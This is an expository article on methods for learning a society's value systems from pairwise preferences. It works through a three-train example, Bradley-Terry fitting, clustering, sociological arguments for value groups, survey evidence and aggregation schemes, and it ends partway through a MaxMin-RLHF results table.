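# Learning a society's value systems from preferences, group by group

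## Values, value systems and pairwise preferences

Learning a society's value systems is a problem in artificial intelligence research. A program receives many people's choices and their judgements about what promotes values such as comfort or safety. It has to infer what each value means in the given domain and the few different ways people rank the values. Software that acts for people, such as a route planner, could then follow their priorities and report which ones it is following.

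Two papers set out the problem in its current form. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) deals with one-off choices, such as which train to take. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to sequences of decisions. Both papers separate what a value means from how much priority each person gives it. Two travellers may agree that a direct train is more comfortable than one with two changes, and still take different trains because one of them cares more about the fare.

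### Three trains

*Teaching Values to Machines*, a 2026 paper on language models, follows Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, in which it finds ten basic values that are stable, abstract goals guiding people through life. The formal work uses a less demanding definition, in which a **value** is a label, such as "comfort", for something people hold worth promoting. The label has no definite meaning until someone ties it to a domain. For example, comfort has to do with changes and waiting on a train journey, but more to do with pain on a hospital ward.

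Suppose a traveller can reach a city by any of three trains. The express is fast and expensive, and requires an awkward change. The regional train is slow and cheap. The direct train falls between them on time and fare, and requires no change. Each train is an **entity**, a general term for anything that people compare. In other domains, the entities might be courses of action or the outcomes of a government policy.

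An **alignment function** scores how well each entity promotes one value. The table gives three such functions, with illustrative numbers. A high score means the train does well on that value, so a 3 for cost means a cheap ticket.

| Train | Time | Cost | Comfort | Total for a hurried traveller | Total for a thrifty traveller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
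| Regional | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

The columns for time, cost and comfort together make up the **grounding**, which is the meaning of all the values in this domain. Strictly, a grounding consists only of the orderings, one for each value. On comfort, for instance, the direct train comes first, then the regional, then the express. Each ordering is a weak order, which means that it ranks every option and allows ties. The scores are a convenient way to write the orderings down.

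A **value system** is a person's overall ordering of the entities, given the grounding. The papers represent it with **value weights**, non-negative numbers that sum to 1 and state how much each value counts. The total for a train $e$ is then a weighted sum:

$$A_W(e) = w_{time}A_{time}(e) + w_{cost}A_{cost}(e) + w_{comfort}A_{comfort}(e)$$

The hurried traveller in the table has weights of 0.6 for time, 0.2 for cost and 0.2 for comfort. The express therefore scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.0, the highest total. The thrifty traveller has weights of 0.2 for time, 0.6 for cost and 0.2 for comfort, which reverses the ranking to regional, direct, express. The grounding is the same for both travellers, who agree on which train is quicker, cheaper or more comfortable.

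The **value system of a society** consists of one shared grounding, a set of group value systems, and an assignment of each person to one of those systems. The number of groups can range from one, containing everybody, to the number of people. The grounding has to be shared so that people's weights can be compared. If comfort means quiet to one traveller and legroom to another, it makes little sense to say that the first gives comfort twice as much weight as the second does. Whether people share a meaning is an empirical question, and the method assumes near-agreement.

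Weights are easy to misread because an agent may choose an option that does worse on the value it weights most. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on individuals, makes this point with the example of a driver who weights efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability. A short, congested route through the city scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, while a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway, so the driver takes the motorway because the fuel saved makes up for the lost time.

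If we measure fuel in a unit twice as large, the sustainability scores halve to −1.0 and −0.6, and the same weights give −4.6 for the city and −4.8 for the motorway. The preference flips, although the routes and weights are the same. "Efficiency counts double" therefore has meaning only relative to the scale of the alignment functions. Likewise, readers can't interpret a group's weight of 0.7 on time without knowing how the study scaled time. This is especially important when a program learned the alignment functions, because it also set the scale.

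The weighted sum also limits which preferences the model can represent. Weights cannot be negative, so it cannot represent someone who wants a value demoted. A single set of weights also cannot describe a driver who cares about speed on the open road but about emissions in a crowded district, a case that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave for future work. They accept these limits largely because people can read and compare weights, whereas a more flexible function, such as a neural network, would be hard to interpret.

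### From scores to choices

People usually cannot report their alignment scores, but most can compare two trains, and the method requires only such comparisons from them. Each record in the data holds a pair of entities and a label, which is 1 if the person prefers the first, 0 if they prefer the second, and 0.5 if they are indifferent.

Answers to "Which of these trains is more comfortable?" give information about the grounding, while answers to "Which would you take?" give information about the value system. When the express and the regional train are offered in that order, both travellers in the example answer 0 on comfort because they find the regional train more comfortable. When asked which they would take, the hurried traveller answers 1 and the thrifty one answers 0.

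Something has to connect these labels with the scores. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use the **Bradley-Terry model**, which carries the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first option:

$$p(e, e') = \frac{\exp A(e)}{\exp A(e) + \exp A(e')}$$

For the hurried traveller, the express scores 2 and the regional train scores 1, so the probability of preferring the express is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. For the thrifty traveller, the scores are 0.8 and 2.2, and the probability drops to 0.20. Equal scores give 0.5, which matches the label for indifference.

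The model predicts probabilities, so an occasional odd choice does not refute it. A hurried traveller who takes the regional train about one time in four is behaving consistently with a 0.73 probability of choosing the alternative. Only the difference between the scores matters, so 12 and 11 also give 0.73. Stretching the scale to scores of 20 and 10 keeps the same order but raises the probability above 0.9999. Two sets of scores can therefore represent the same value system, in the sense of the same ordering, but differ greatly in how reliably they predict people will follow it.

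To fit the model, the program starts with arbitrary scores, computes a probability for every recorded pair, and adjusts the scores so that the recorded answers become more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual answer. When the model gives the express a probability of 0.73, the penalty is 0.31 if the traveller took the express and 1.31 if the traveller took the regional train. The same formula works for both kinds of question, using the score for a single value in one and the weighted total in the other.

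In their paper on individuals, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the data record the strength of each preference and a chain of comparisons links all the options, a perfect fit recovers the true scores up to an added constant, which has no effect on any choice. Labels of 1, 0 and 0.5 carry less information because they give only the direction of each preference. The size of the gap between two options' scores shows up, if at all, only in how often the answers go the other way.

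Clustering means sorting people into groups of similar members when nobody has supplied the groups beforehand. This is difficult here because fitting a group's weights requires knowing its members, who can only be identified using those weights. **Expectation-maximization**, or EM, gets around this by alternating between the two steps. It starts with a guess, such as two arbitrary sets of weights, and assigns each traveller to the set that better predicts their choices. It then refits each set to the people assigned to it, reassigns everyone, and repeats until little changes. A traveller who chose both other trains over the express would join the thrifty group and shift its weights slightly towards her own choices. In textbook EM, each person belongs to every group with some probability, while the version in the 2025 paper assigns each person to only one. The procedure can settle on a grouping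 that is better than similar groupings but not the best overall, and a different first guess may lead to different groups.

### Where the task comes from

Value learning is the idea that a machine should learn values from data instead of receiving them as hand-written rules. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) argued for it on the grounds that goals that are simple to write down leave out most of what people care about. A machine designed to maximize signs of human happiness, for example, would do best by building vast numbers of cheap, smiling animatronic figures. Soares compared the problem to recognizing cats in video. Writing a formal rule for what a cat looks like is difficult if not impossible, but a system can learn to recognize one from labelled examples.

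A program that learns from data can learn the wrong feature when two features always occur together. Soares illustrated this with an old parable about a program for spotting tanks hidden in woodland. The program did very well on its test photographs but badly on new ones. All the pictures with tanks came from a cloudy day and all the pictures without them from a sunny one, so the program had learned to detect brightness. Similarly, if every comfortable train in the data is also expensive, a program may learn "expensive" as the meaning of "comfort", and its answers on those data will still look perfect.

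Soares was writing about a superintelligent machine. The work on societies belongs to a more modest programme called value awareness engineering, which tries to give software explicit representations of values to reason with. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) defines a value-aware system as one that identifies and understands a person's value system, abides by it, and explains behaviour in terms of it. Osman complains that AI research has mostly specified values by label alone. The label "fairness" leaves much unspecified, since economists have the Gini index, the Palma ratio, the Theil index and many other formulas just for income inequality.

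Osman addresses this by learning the meaning from the people concerned. In a study with the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, doctors mark whether the action in each patient case promotes, demotes or does not affect each of four principles of medical ethics. An algorithm then searches for the formulas that best fit their answers. Much of this research is Spanish. The European Innovation Council lists Spain's national research council, CSIC, as coordinator of VALAWAI, a project on value-aware AI with about €3.9 million in EU funding. The Spanish project VAE supports both Osman's work at CSIC and the work of the Madrid group that wrote the papers on societies.

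The other precursor is value inference, which Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, divide into three steps: identifying the values that matter in a context, estimating how each person prioritizes them, and aggregating the individual value systems into one for the society. Their example is a public consultation on COVID-19 rules, in which the program's estimate for one participant, Amber, might differ noticeably from the result for society. The list of values may omit something she cares about (a fault of identification), or the program may have misinterpreted her behaviour (a fault of estimation). If she disputes that she differs from society at all, the aggregation needs to be re-examined.

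Liscio and colleagues doubt that computation alone can do this. Questionnaires tend to produce hypothetical answers that do not match real behaviour, and behaviour often leaves the underlying values implicit. They want people to give reasons for their choices and reflect on what the program infers from them. The methods for learning group value systems rely much more on the comparisons, which makes them easier to run on a large sample but gives Amber fewer chances to object to what the program infers.

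Unlike this scheme, the Madrid group's method takes the list of value labels as an input instead of identifying the values itself. It also learns what the labels mean, a step that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues observe is missing from value inference. Somebody or something has to establish how far each train promotes comfort before anyone can estimate how much weight a traveller gives to comfort.

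The larger change is that this method estimates a separate value system for each group directly from its members' choices, whereas earlier methods first obtained each person's value system and then combined them all into one. Liscio and colleagues had already noted that when people cluster around several positions, a single consensus might represent nobody. In the three-train example, with equal numbers of hurried and thrifty travellers, averaging the weights gives 0.4 for time, 0.4 for cost and 0.2 for comfort. The regional train then comes first with a total of 1.6, even though every hurried traveller ranks it last.

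## Why a society may hold several value systems

The misleading average is a good reason to keep the hurried and the thrifty travellers apart once somebody has found the two groups. It is no reason to expect groups in the first place. People's priorities might differ without any pattern, and any sorting into a few groups would then be arbitrary. The expectation comes from sociology, and the argument behind it has four steps:

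1. People acquire values by growing up among others who already hold them. Sociologists call this **socialization**.
2. Members of one society learn a common stock of values, so nearly all of them recognise security or comfort as worth something.
3. Upbringing varies with social position, which includes a family's income, education, occupation and place of residence.
4. People who grow up in similar surroundings, or in the same **milieu**, therefore come to rank the common values in similar ways.

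If all this holds, a society has one set of values and several ways of ranking them, each typical of a milieu. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the argument only a few sentences in their 2025 paper, citing Georg Simmel, Émile Durkheim and Talcott Parsons for the idea that socialization reproduces value systems over time, and a handbook on Pierre Bourdieu for the influence of a shared milieu. In 2026 Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues added the World Values Survey, in which people from different countries differ in their opinions. But differences between countries only weakly support a claim about groups within one country, and the sociologists themselves disagree about how much diversity to expect.

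### Durkheim, Parsons and Bourdieu

Durkheim comes closest to stating the whole argument. In *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893), he used the term "collective consciousness" for the beliefs and sentiments that average members of a society share. He argued that as occupations specialize, these beliefs become more general and abstract, leaving individuals more room to differ. In his writing on education, he described how a society gives all its children a common base but brings them up differently in town and country, and in middle-class and working-class homes. He thought it unjust that birth should decide a child's upbringing, but he expected upbringing to stay diverse even if that injustice ended, because different occupations call for different habits of mind.

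Parsons's theory supports the shared vocabulary much better than the diversity of value systems. In *The Social System* (1951), he argued that social order is possible among people with their own interests because children internalize a common set of standards, so that as adults they largely want to do what their roles demand. He allowed the standards to vary by role. A doctor, unlike a businessman, is supposed to put the client's welfare ahead of profit. But the whole society, including businessmen, endorses that difference, and Parsons tended to treat people who departed from the common pattern as deviant. Taken alone, his theory suggests that a society would have a single value system.

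The explanation for this diversity comes mainly from Bourdieu. He used the word **habitus** for the lasting dispositions, such as tastes and ways of judging, that people acquire from the conditions they grew up in and carry into new situations. In *Distinction* (1979) he used French surveys to connect tastes in food, music and furnishing with people's money and education. On this view, someone who grew up counting fares may still look at the price first long after they can afford the express. Bourdieu thought that the habitus works mostly without deliberation, which is a reason to infer people's priorities from their choices rather than ask them to state them. He also thought that it affects what people see in a thing, so one word may mean different things in different classes. The habitus would then threaten the shared grounding as well as produce the different rankings.

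Bourdieu's account alone, however, doesn't establish that people form separate groups with different priorities. He pictured social positions as points in a space without sharp borders, with the amount of a person's resources along one axis and the mix of money and education along another. If priorities follow position, they will also change gradually across that space. Separate groups require a further assumption, for instance that people bunch together in a few positions, or that like-minded people spend time together and grow more alike. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues claim only that we can expect "regularities" among people in the same social groups, which is a weaker claim than that people fall into clusters, and easier to defend.

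### Common values across countries

Psychologists have studied the shared vocabulary of values on a large scale. Oyserman (2015), in *Values, Psychology of*, describes values as both structures that individuals internalize and priorities that societies and other groups hold, so researchers can study them at either level. The best-known list comes from Schwartz (1994), whose *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* proposed ten types of value as potentially universal and assessed them with 97 samples from 44 countries.

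He arranged the ten in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism, are easy to pursue together, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. The circle reduces to two oppositions:

- **Openness to change** (self-direction, stimulation, hedonism) against **conservation** (security, conformity, tradition).
- **Self-transcendence** (benevolence, universalism) against **self-enhancement** (achievement, power).

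In this theory, people everywhere recognise all ten values but differ in which they put first. *Studying Values* (Schwartz, 2011) distinguishes these basic values, on which individuals in all cultures differ, from a further set of cultural values, on which whole societies differ.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined how much people's rankings of values vary from country to country. They used three datasets that measured values in different ways: one of 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, and two of representative samples, with 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement on value priorities. People everywhere rated values to do with autonomy, relatedness and competence as important, with high agreement, and only conformity values looked like a good measure of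 culture as a system of shared meanings. Fischer and Schwartz concluded that the data refute strong claims that culture determines values.

This supports the common vocabulary, but it also weakens the argument for groups. If people agree on much of the ranking as well as on the list, there is less diversity for groups to account for. The result also suggests that nationality is a poor guide to a person's value system.

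### Value types in Europe

Vladimir Magun and Maksim Rudnev found that European countries' averages on Schwartz's values lie close together compared with the spread among each country's residents. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel argued in 2010 that differences between countries are much larger than those within them, but this does not hold for Schwartz's values in Europe. Magun and Rudnev then looked for types of people found across countries.

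*Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe* (Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt, 2013) uses answers from 61,299 people in 33 countries, mostly from the 2008 round of the European Social Survey. Respondents read 21 short descriptions of people who value different things and rated how similar each person was to them, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The researchers subtracted each respondent's average rating from their scores, so that a score measures how much someone prefers one value over the rest.

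They sorted the respondents with **latent class analysis**, a statistical method that assumes each person belongs to one of several hidden classes, each with a typical pattern of answers. The method estimates these patterns, the size of each class and each person's probability of belonging to it. The researchers added classes one at a time until a statistical test showed no further improvement, and settled on six.

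| Class | Share of Europeans | Openness or conservation | Self-transcendence or self-enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Openness, moderately | Self-transcendence, strongly |
| 2 | 9% | Conservation, strongly | Self-transcendence, strongly |
| 3 | 15% | Conservation, weakly | Self-transcendence, strongly |
| 4 | 38% | Hardly any preference | Self-transcendence, very weakly |
| 5 | 23% | Conservation, moderately | Self-transcendence, moderately |
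| 6 | 5% | Openness, moderately | Self-enhancement, weakly |

The table helps reconcile these types with the consensus that Fischer and Schwartz reported. In five classes, which together make up 95% of the population, the average member puts self-transcendence above self-enhancement. The classes differ mostly in how strongly they hold this preference and in how they value openness and conservation.

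All six classes occur in each of the 33 countries, but in very different proportions. Class 3 includes 36% of the French but 4% of Russians. Classes 1 and 3 together make up 45% of the population in the Nordic countries and 12% in the post-communist ones, and their combined share correlates with national income per head at 0.85. Where people live is therefore related to which ordering they are likely to hold, although it is far from determining any individual's ordering.

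The link with income has two possible explanations. People who grow up in rich countries may learn different priorities, as the socialization argument requires, or people may adjust their priorities to their current means, so that a traveller is thrifty because money is short this year. The difference matters in practice because, under the second explanation, a value system would have to be relearned whenever people's incomes changed.

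Some evidence favours the lasting kind. Rudnev, Magun and Schmidt (2014), in *The Stability of the Value Typology of Europeans*, compared the survey rounds of 2008, 2010 and 2012, with 155,467 respondents in all. They considered whether the economic crisis of those years might have shrunk the class most associated with prosperity, but found that the classes' shares within countries stayed stable. Four years is a short time, though, and because the survey questioned different people in each round, it cannot show whether individuals kept their priorities.

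There were five classes in each of those rounds, not six. The published version of the original study, also called *Within- and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe* (Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt, 2016), covers 29 countries and has five classes too. The six-class and five-class results both came mainly from the 2008 data, so the difference reflects the researchers' choices of countries and model, not a change in what Europeans value.

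All these surveys are also about life in general. Somebody who puts security first in life may or may not put comfort first on a train, and the same traveller may want speed on a business trip and a low fare on a family holiday. The European types make it plausible that a few orderings could describe a population fairly well, but they don't show which orderings to expect in a particular domain.

### Social position and values in the United States

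Within a single country, the link between social position and values can be weak. Klaus Desmet and Romain Wacziarg divided respondents to the US General Social Survey from 1972 to 2016 by eleven traits, including gender, religion, ethnic origin, family income, region and education. They found extremely small differences in values between the groups (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Cultural Divide*, 2018).

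Comparisons of this kind cast some doubt on the claim that people from one milieu rank values alike. One possible reply is that a single trait is a poor measure of a milieu, which combines income, schooling, place and family history. Even so, splitting a sample by income or education will probably not produce groups that each have their own value system. If such groups exist, it makes more sense to look for them in people's values or choices.

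Desmet and Wacziarg took that approach with Ignacio Ortuño-Ortín. According to *Polarization in the United States Reconsidered*, from Stanford's democracy research centre (CDDRL), individuals in their model move from groups with which they share fewer values to groups with which they share more, until the differences within groups are as small as possible. This process closely resembles expectation-maximization.

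Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023), in *Endogenous Partitions*, applied the method to survey data from 81 countries between 1980 and 2020. They reported that heterogeneity in values was an order of magnitude smaller within the resulting groups than within groups defined by traits such as gender, income or ethnicity. The comparison favours the values-based groups because the method chooses them to make differences within groups small. It would produce groups with similar values even in a population with no natural groups.

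### Priorities may vary continuously

That last possibility is the most serious difficulty for the argument. People obviously differ in their priorities, but they may differ in the way they differ in height, with every intermediate case present and no gap anywhere. (Schwartz's circle is a separate matter. It implies that kinds of value shade into one another, and leaves open whether kinds of people do.)

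In the three-train example, a continuous population can easily look divided. Suppose every traveller gives comfort a weight of 0.2 and splits the remaining 0.8 between time and cost, with the weights on time spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6. The hurried and thrifty travellers are then two ends of one range, not separate groups. If everyone takes the train with the highest total, those with a time weight below about 0.43 take the regional train and those above it take the express.

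Travellers at 0.42 and 0.45 have almost the same priorities but take different trains, while the traveller at 0.45 takes the same train as the one at 0.60. The split comes from the trains on offer, which include nothing between the express and the regional train that a traveller in the middle would prefer to both. A study could reveal the spread of priorities by offering many pairs of trains with different fares and times, since people would then switch at different points. With only a few pairs, a clean division in people's choices is weak evidence that their values are divided.

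Latent class analysis has a related weakness. Its standard form assumes that people's answers are uncorrelated within each class. But if people vary smoothly along a scale from openness to conservation, those who like adventure will also tend to like novelty, everywhere on the scale. The model can account for that correlation only by dividing the scale into classes, and more classes will account for more of it.

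The results of Rudnev and colleagues are fairly consistent with this worry. Two common measures of fit improved with every class they added, by shrinking amounts, for as long as the software could complete the calculation. They chose five classes because a separate test found no significant gain from a sixth. The class profiles had correlations between 0.976 and 0.997 from round to round, so the classes are unlikely to be a fluke of one sample. But a continuous population that keeps its shape would be cut in about the same places each time, so this stability doesn't show whether the classes are discrete. Statistical tests for the number of groups can help, but they also have limits.

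The best reply is to drop the claim that the groups are natural kinds and treat a group's value system as a summary, like a clothing size. Shops sell shirts in small, medium and large although people's bodies vary continuously, and the sizes are useful as long as most people fit one of them reasonably well. The formal definition requires nothing more. A researcher can then say "three value systems describe these travellers to this accuracy" but not "this society has three value systems". People near a boundary may also change groups when the data change slightly.

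### Groups without members who know it

Members of class 3 in France and Russia share a pattern of answers, but they have no organisation, and most would not recognise themselves in the description. In the 1980s, Bourdieu warned sociologists against mistaking such "classes on paper" for actual groups. Grouping people who occupy similar positions may help an analyst predict their behaviour, but they become an actual group only if somebody mobilises them and they come to see themselves as one.

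Such groups can exist before political parties line up with them. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2025), in *Latent Polarization*, found that the division between values-based clusters in the United States had been high and relatively stable for forty years. The division in values between voters of the two main parties was smaller, but it has grown since the 1990s and is now approaching that between the clusters. The researchers argue that the parties have come to line up with clusters that already existed, and that the American culture war "has been latent for decades" (quoted in UCLA Anderson Review).

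A route planner can recommend suitable routes to thrifty travellers whether or not they think of themselves as a group. In a public consultation, whether they do matters a good deal, because nobody has elected a spokesperson for a cluster and its members may not want one. Naming a cluster after a social group is also risky. For example, low earners can be overrepresented among thrifty travellers even if most thrifty travellers are not low earners and most low earners are not thrifty.

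A label can also hide differences among the people who share it. A group whose weight on time averages 0.6 may include people at 0.45 and people at 0.75. It may also include a wheelchair user who usually picks fast trains but cannot change trains as the express requires. A recommender using the group's weights would still suggest the express to that traveller. Adding groups reduces the problem, but a need that few people share may never get its own group.

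Researchers can at least detect these differences. Magun and colleagues calculated how strong each person's preferences were, ignoring direction, before averaging over the class. Class 4 had the lowest figure, 0.7, against 1.5 for class 2. Strong but opposite preferences cancelling out therefore cannot explain class 4's flat profile. They acknowledged that the profile may partly reflect a habit of giving similar ratings to everything, which pairwise comparisons would avoid because they use no rating scale.

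The class probabilities from latent class analysis also show which people are borderline cases. With pairwise data, a researcher can check how often each person's choices contradict their group's value system and look separately at the people that system fits worst.

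## Choosing one aggregate, a model for each person or a set of groups

A study of people's value systems can produce one aggregate for everybody, a model of each person, or a set of groups. The choice depends mainly on what the result is for.

Suppose a rail company can afford only one new service to the city. All its passengers will get the same train, so the company needs a single ranking of the options. An aggregate value system provides that ranking directly, but with individual or group models, the company also needs a rule for combining them.

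A route planner can recommend the express to one traveller and the regional train to another. Its recommendations should fit the priorities of the person using it, so a model for each person is the natural choice. When the planner has data on too few of a person's choices, it can use a group's value system instead.

A transport ministry may only want a description of how travellers differ. An average hides the differences, and ten thousand sets of weights, one per traveller, are too many to read. A few groups can show where the main disagreements lie and roughly how many people are on each side. Many projects mix these uses. A public consultation, for instance, begins as a description and ends in a binding decision.

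### Aggregation by distance

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, look for the value system that lies closest to everyone's. They measure closeness with this formula:

$$U_p = \left[\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_i\,\bigl|R_i[j]-R_S[j]\bigr|^p\right]^{1/p}$$

Here $R_i[j]$ is the rank or weight that person $i$ gives to value $j$, $R_S[j]$ is its rank or weight in the aggregate, and $w_i$ is the person's influence. The program finds the aggregate that minimizes $U_p$.

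The number $p$ sets how much large gaps matter. At $p=1$, one person with a gap of 0.8 counts the same as eight people with gaps of 0.1. At $p=2$ the formula squares each gap, so that one person counts eight times as much as the other eight together. At $p=\infty$ only the largest gap counts. Lera-Leri and colleagues call $p=1$ utilitarian, because it serves total welfare, and $p=\infty$ egalitarian, because it serves the person worst off under the aggregate.

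For example, suppose five people give a value the weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and all have equal influence.

| $p$ | Aggregate weight | Total distance | Largest distance | Distance to the nearest person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 1.92 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 1.96 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| ∞ | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

At $p=1$ the aggregate is the median, which matches three people exactly, however far away the other two are. If one of the three changed sides, the median would jump to 0.9. At $p=2$ the aggregate is the mean, and at $p=\infty$ it is the midpoint between the two extremes, neither of which is close to anyone's own value. A larger $p$ spreads the dissatisfaction more evenly, but the aggregate is still a single number and can't represent both camps.

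Calling the median "utilitarian" also assumes that a person's loss grows in proportion to distance. If the loss grows with the square of the distance, the mean rather than the median gives the highest total welfare.

The method lets each person interpret a value differently, so it aggregates the meanings of the values separately from the priorities. Lera-Leri and colleagues give the example of funeral dress, where black shows respect in Western cultures and white does in Asian ones. An average of the two would make both colours mildly respectful, a view that nobody holds. The Madrid group's shared grounding avoids such averages only where people agree on what a value means.

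### What the aggregates look like on real data

Lera-Leri and colleagues applied the method to 34 countries in the European Values Study, a large survey, treating each country as one individual. They compared two values, religiosity and permissiveness. A country's preference for religiosity is the share of its respondents who consider religion important in their lives, which ranges from 0.22 in Czechia to 0.94 in Georgia. A country with a share above 0.5 counts as preferring religiosity. The researchers ran the aggregation twice, once with all countries weighted equally and once with countries weighted by population.

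| $p$ | Preference for religiosity, equal influence | Preference for religiosity, influence by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

With influence weighted by population, the aggregate for Europe favors permissiveness at $p=2$ and religiosity at $p=3$ on the same data. At $p=\infty$ the influence weights drop out of the formula, so the two columns agree. The figure of 0.580 is halfway between the values for Georgia and Czechia, so Germany and France have no effect on it. "Egalitarian" here means giving weight to the most extreme positions rather than giving everyone an equal say.

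The other case was a 2020 consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality, where residents divided 100 points among six energy policies and gave their reasons. An earlier study had used these answers to estimate how each person ranked five values and which policies each value was relevant to. Aggregating the rankings of 795 participants with $p=1$ put cost-effectiveness and nature joint first. With $p=\infty$, all five values tied at rank 3, the middle of the scale.

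Aggregation worked less well for the meanings, which link values to policies. The most common link, between leadership and the municipality taking charge, appeared in 45.2% of the individual estimates. Because no link had a majority, the aggregate at $p=1$ made every value irrelevant to every policy. At $p=\infty$ every link got the same score of 0.5. Only intermediate settings of $p$ preserved any of what the participants had expressed.

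These results make it hard to recommend a single value of $p$. Lera-Leri and colleagues found that the aggregate had practically reached the egalitarian end by $p=6$ or 7 for the European countries, but only by $p=13$ or 15 for the Dutch residents. They advise decision-makers to plot the results over a range of $p$ before choosing, and to look at who gains and loses. In the Dutch rankings, moving from $p=1$ to $p=\infty$ cut the largest gap between a person and the aggregate from 3 ranks to 2, but raised the average gap by up to 8%. In future work, they planned to find communities of people with similar value systems and aggregate within each.

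### Agreements among those willing to agree

Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, developed a method of this kind, in which the participants form groups while the aggregation is under way. Each participant, whether a person or a country, has its own weights, its own scores for how well each alternative serves each value, and a limit on how far it will move. The procedure has four steps:

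1. Link any two participants whose weights and scores are closer together than the stricter of their limits.
2. Move each participant slightly towards those it has links with, and slightly back towards its own original position.
3. Check the distances again, dropping links that exceed a limit and adding new ones that fall within it.
4. Repeat, with a shrinking pull towards the original positions, until every connected set of participants has settled on one value system.

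In the five-person example, any limit below 0.8 produces two agreements, at 0.1 and 0.9, and nobody has to move. The method is decentralized because participants need to exchange positions only with their neighbours, so no central server has to hold everyone's data. (In the experiments, for simplicity, everyone could reach everyone else.)

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues used the same European survey questions, this time with 36 countries. They gave every country the same limits on how far it would move, based on the distances between all pairs of countries, rather than asking anyone for those limits. With limits at the lower quartile of those distances, the countries formed 11 groups. At the median they formed two groups, and at the upper quartile they formed one. The average distance between the weights of countries in the same group fell from 0.33 with one group to 0.16 with two and 0.02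 with 11.

When the countries are split into two groups, one consists mainly of Eastern European countries, along with Italy and Portugal, and leans towards religiosity. The other is mainly Western European and leans towards permissiveness. A single aggregate has to favour one leaning over the other, and which one it favours depends on $p$ and on the influence of large countries. Using a separate agreement for each group keeps the disagreement visible.

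In the paper, the religious group judges both divorce and same-sex parenthood more favourably than the permissive group does, which looks wrong. In Lera-Leri and colleagues' figures, which come from the same questions, Georgia's religious respondents score same-sex parenthood at −0.71 and Denmark's at 0.25. The labels on the two groups' scores were probably swapped.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also report that utilities fell in a much narrower range with even two agreements than with the single aggregates. They define utility as minus the squared distance from a participant's own position, with a steeper penalty on values that the participant weights heavily. Someone who weights safety at 0.6 loses four times as much from a one-point change in a safety score as someone who weights it at 0.2. The narrower range is weaker evidence than it sounds, because neither $p=1$ nor $p=\infty$ is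 designed to maximize this utility, and splitting people into more similar groups will nearly always bring them closer to their group's position.

The limits are also looser than they appear, because the procedure compares participants' current positions with each other and does not measure how far each person has moved from their original position. Suppose five people who weight safety equally score an option's safety at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, each with a limit of 0.25. Neighbouring scores are close enough to link, and the links hold as the scores converge. All five people end up at 0.5, which is 0.4 from where the outer two began. A study that promises people a veto should therefore check the final agreement against their original positions.

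In the Dutch consultation, with 876 participants, the same three settings of the limits gave 45, 8 and 3 groups. A fourth setting, equal to the largest distance between any two participants, gave a single group. The 45 consisted of one large group and many small ones, often with a single member. A single-member group keeps that person's value system intact but is little help to a council that has to choose a policy. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues preferred the eight groups, which had nearly the same utilities. Becoming an energy supplier for the whole country ranked first in one of these groups and last in another.

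### MaxMin-RLHF and the worst-off group

Developers of language models met a version of the same problem. In **reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's responses. Developers then fit a **reward model**, a function that scores responses to predict these choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula. They train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. The standard version uses one reward model for everybody.

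Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, analysed what this does to a minority. If ten users prefer long answers and one prefers short answers, the pooled data show a 91% preference for length. A single model fits that average as well as it can, and the language model then writes long answers for all eleven. The researchers proved a lower bound on the mismatch between the parameters of the shared model, $\phi^*$, and those of a model for group $u$ alone:

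$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}$$

The group's share of the population is $\eta(u)$, and $D$ limits the size of the features that describe responses. $\epsilon$ is larger when the group's preferences are more distinctive compared with the differences among the other groups. The guaranteed mismatch therefore grows as a group becomes smaller or more unusual. More data of the same kind would not remove the mismatch, because averaging causes it.

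The experiments used the language model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 in place of human annotators. The researchers gave two groups of simulated users different preferences, varied the groups' proportions, and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
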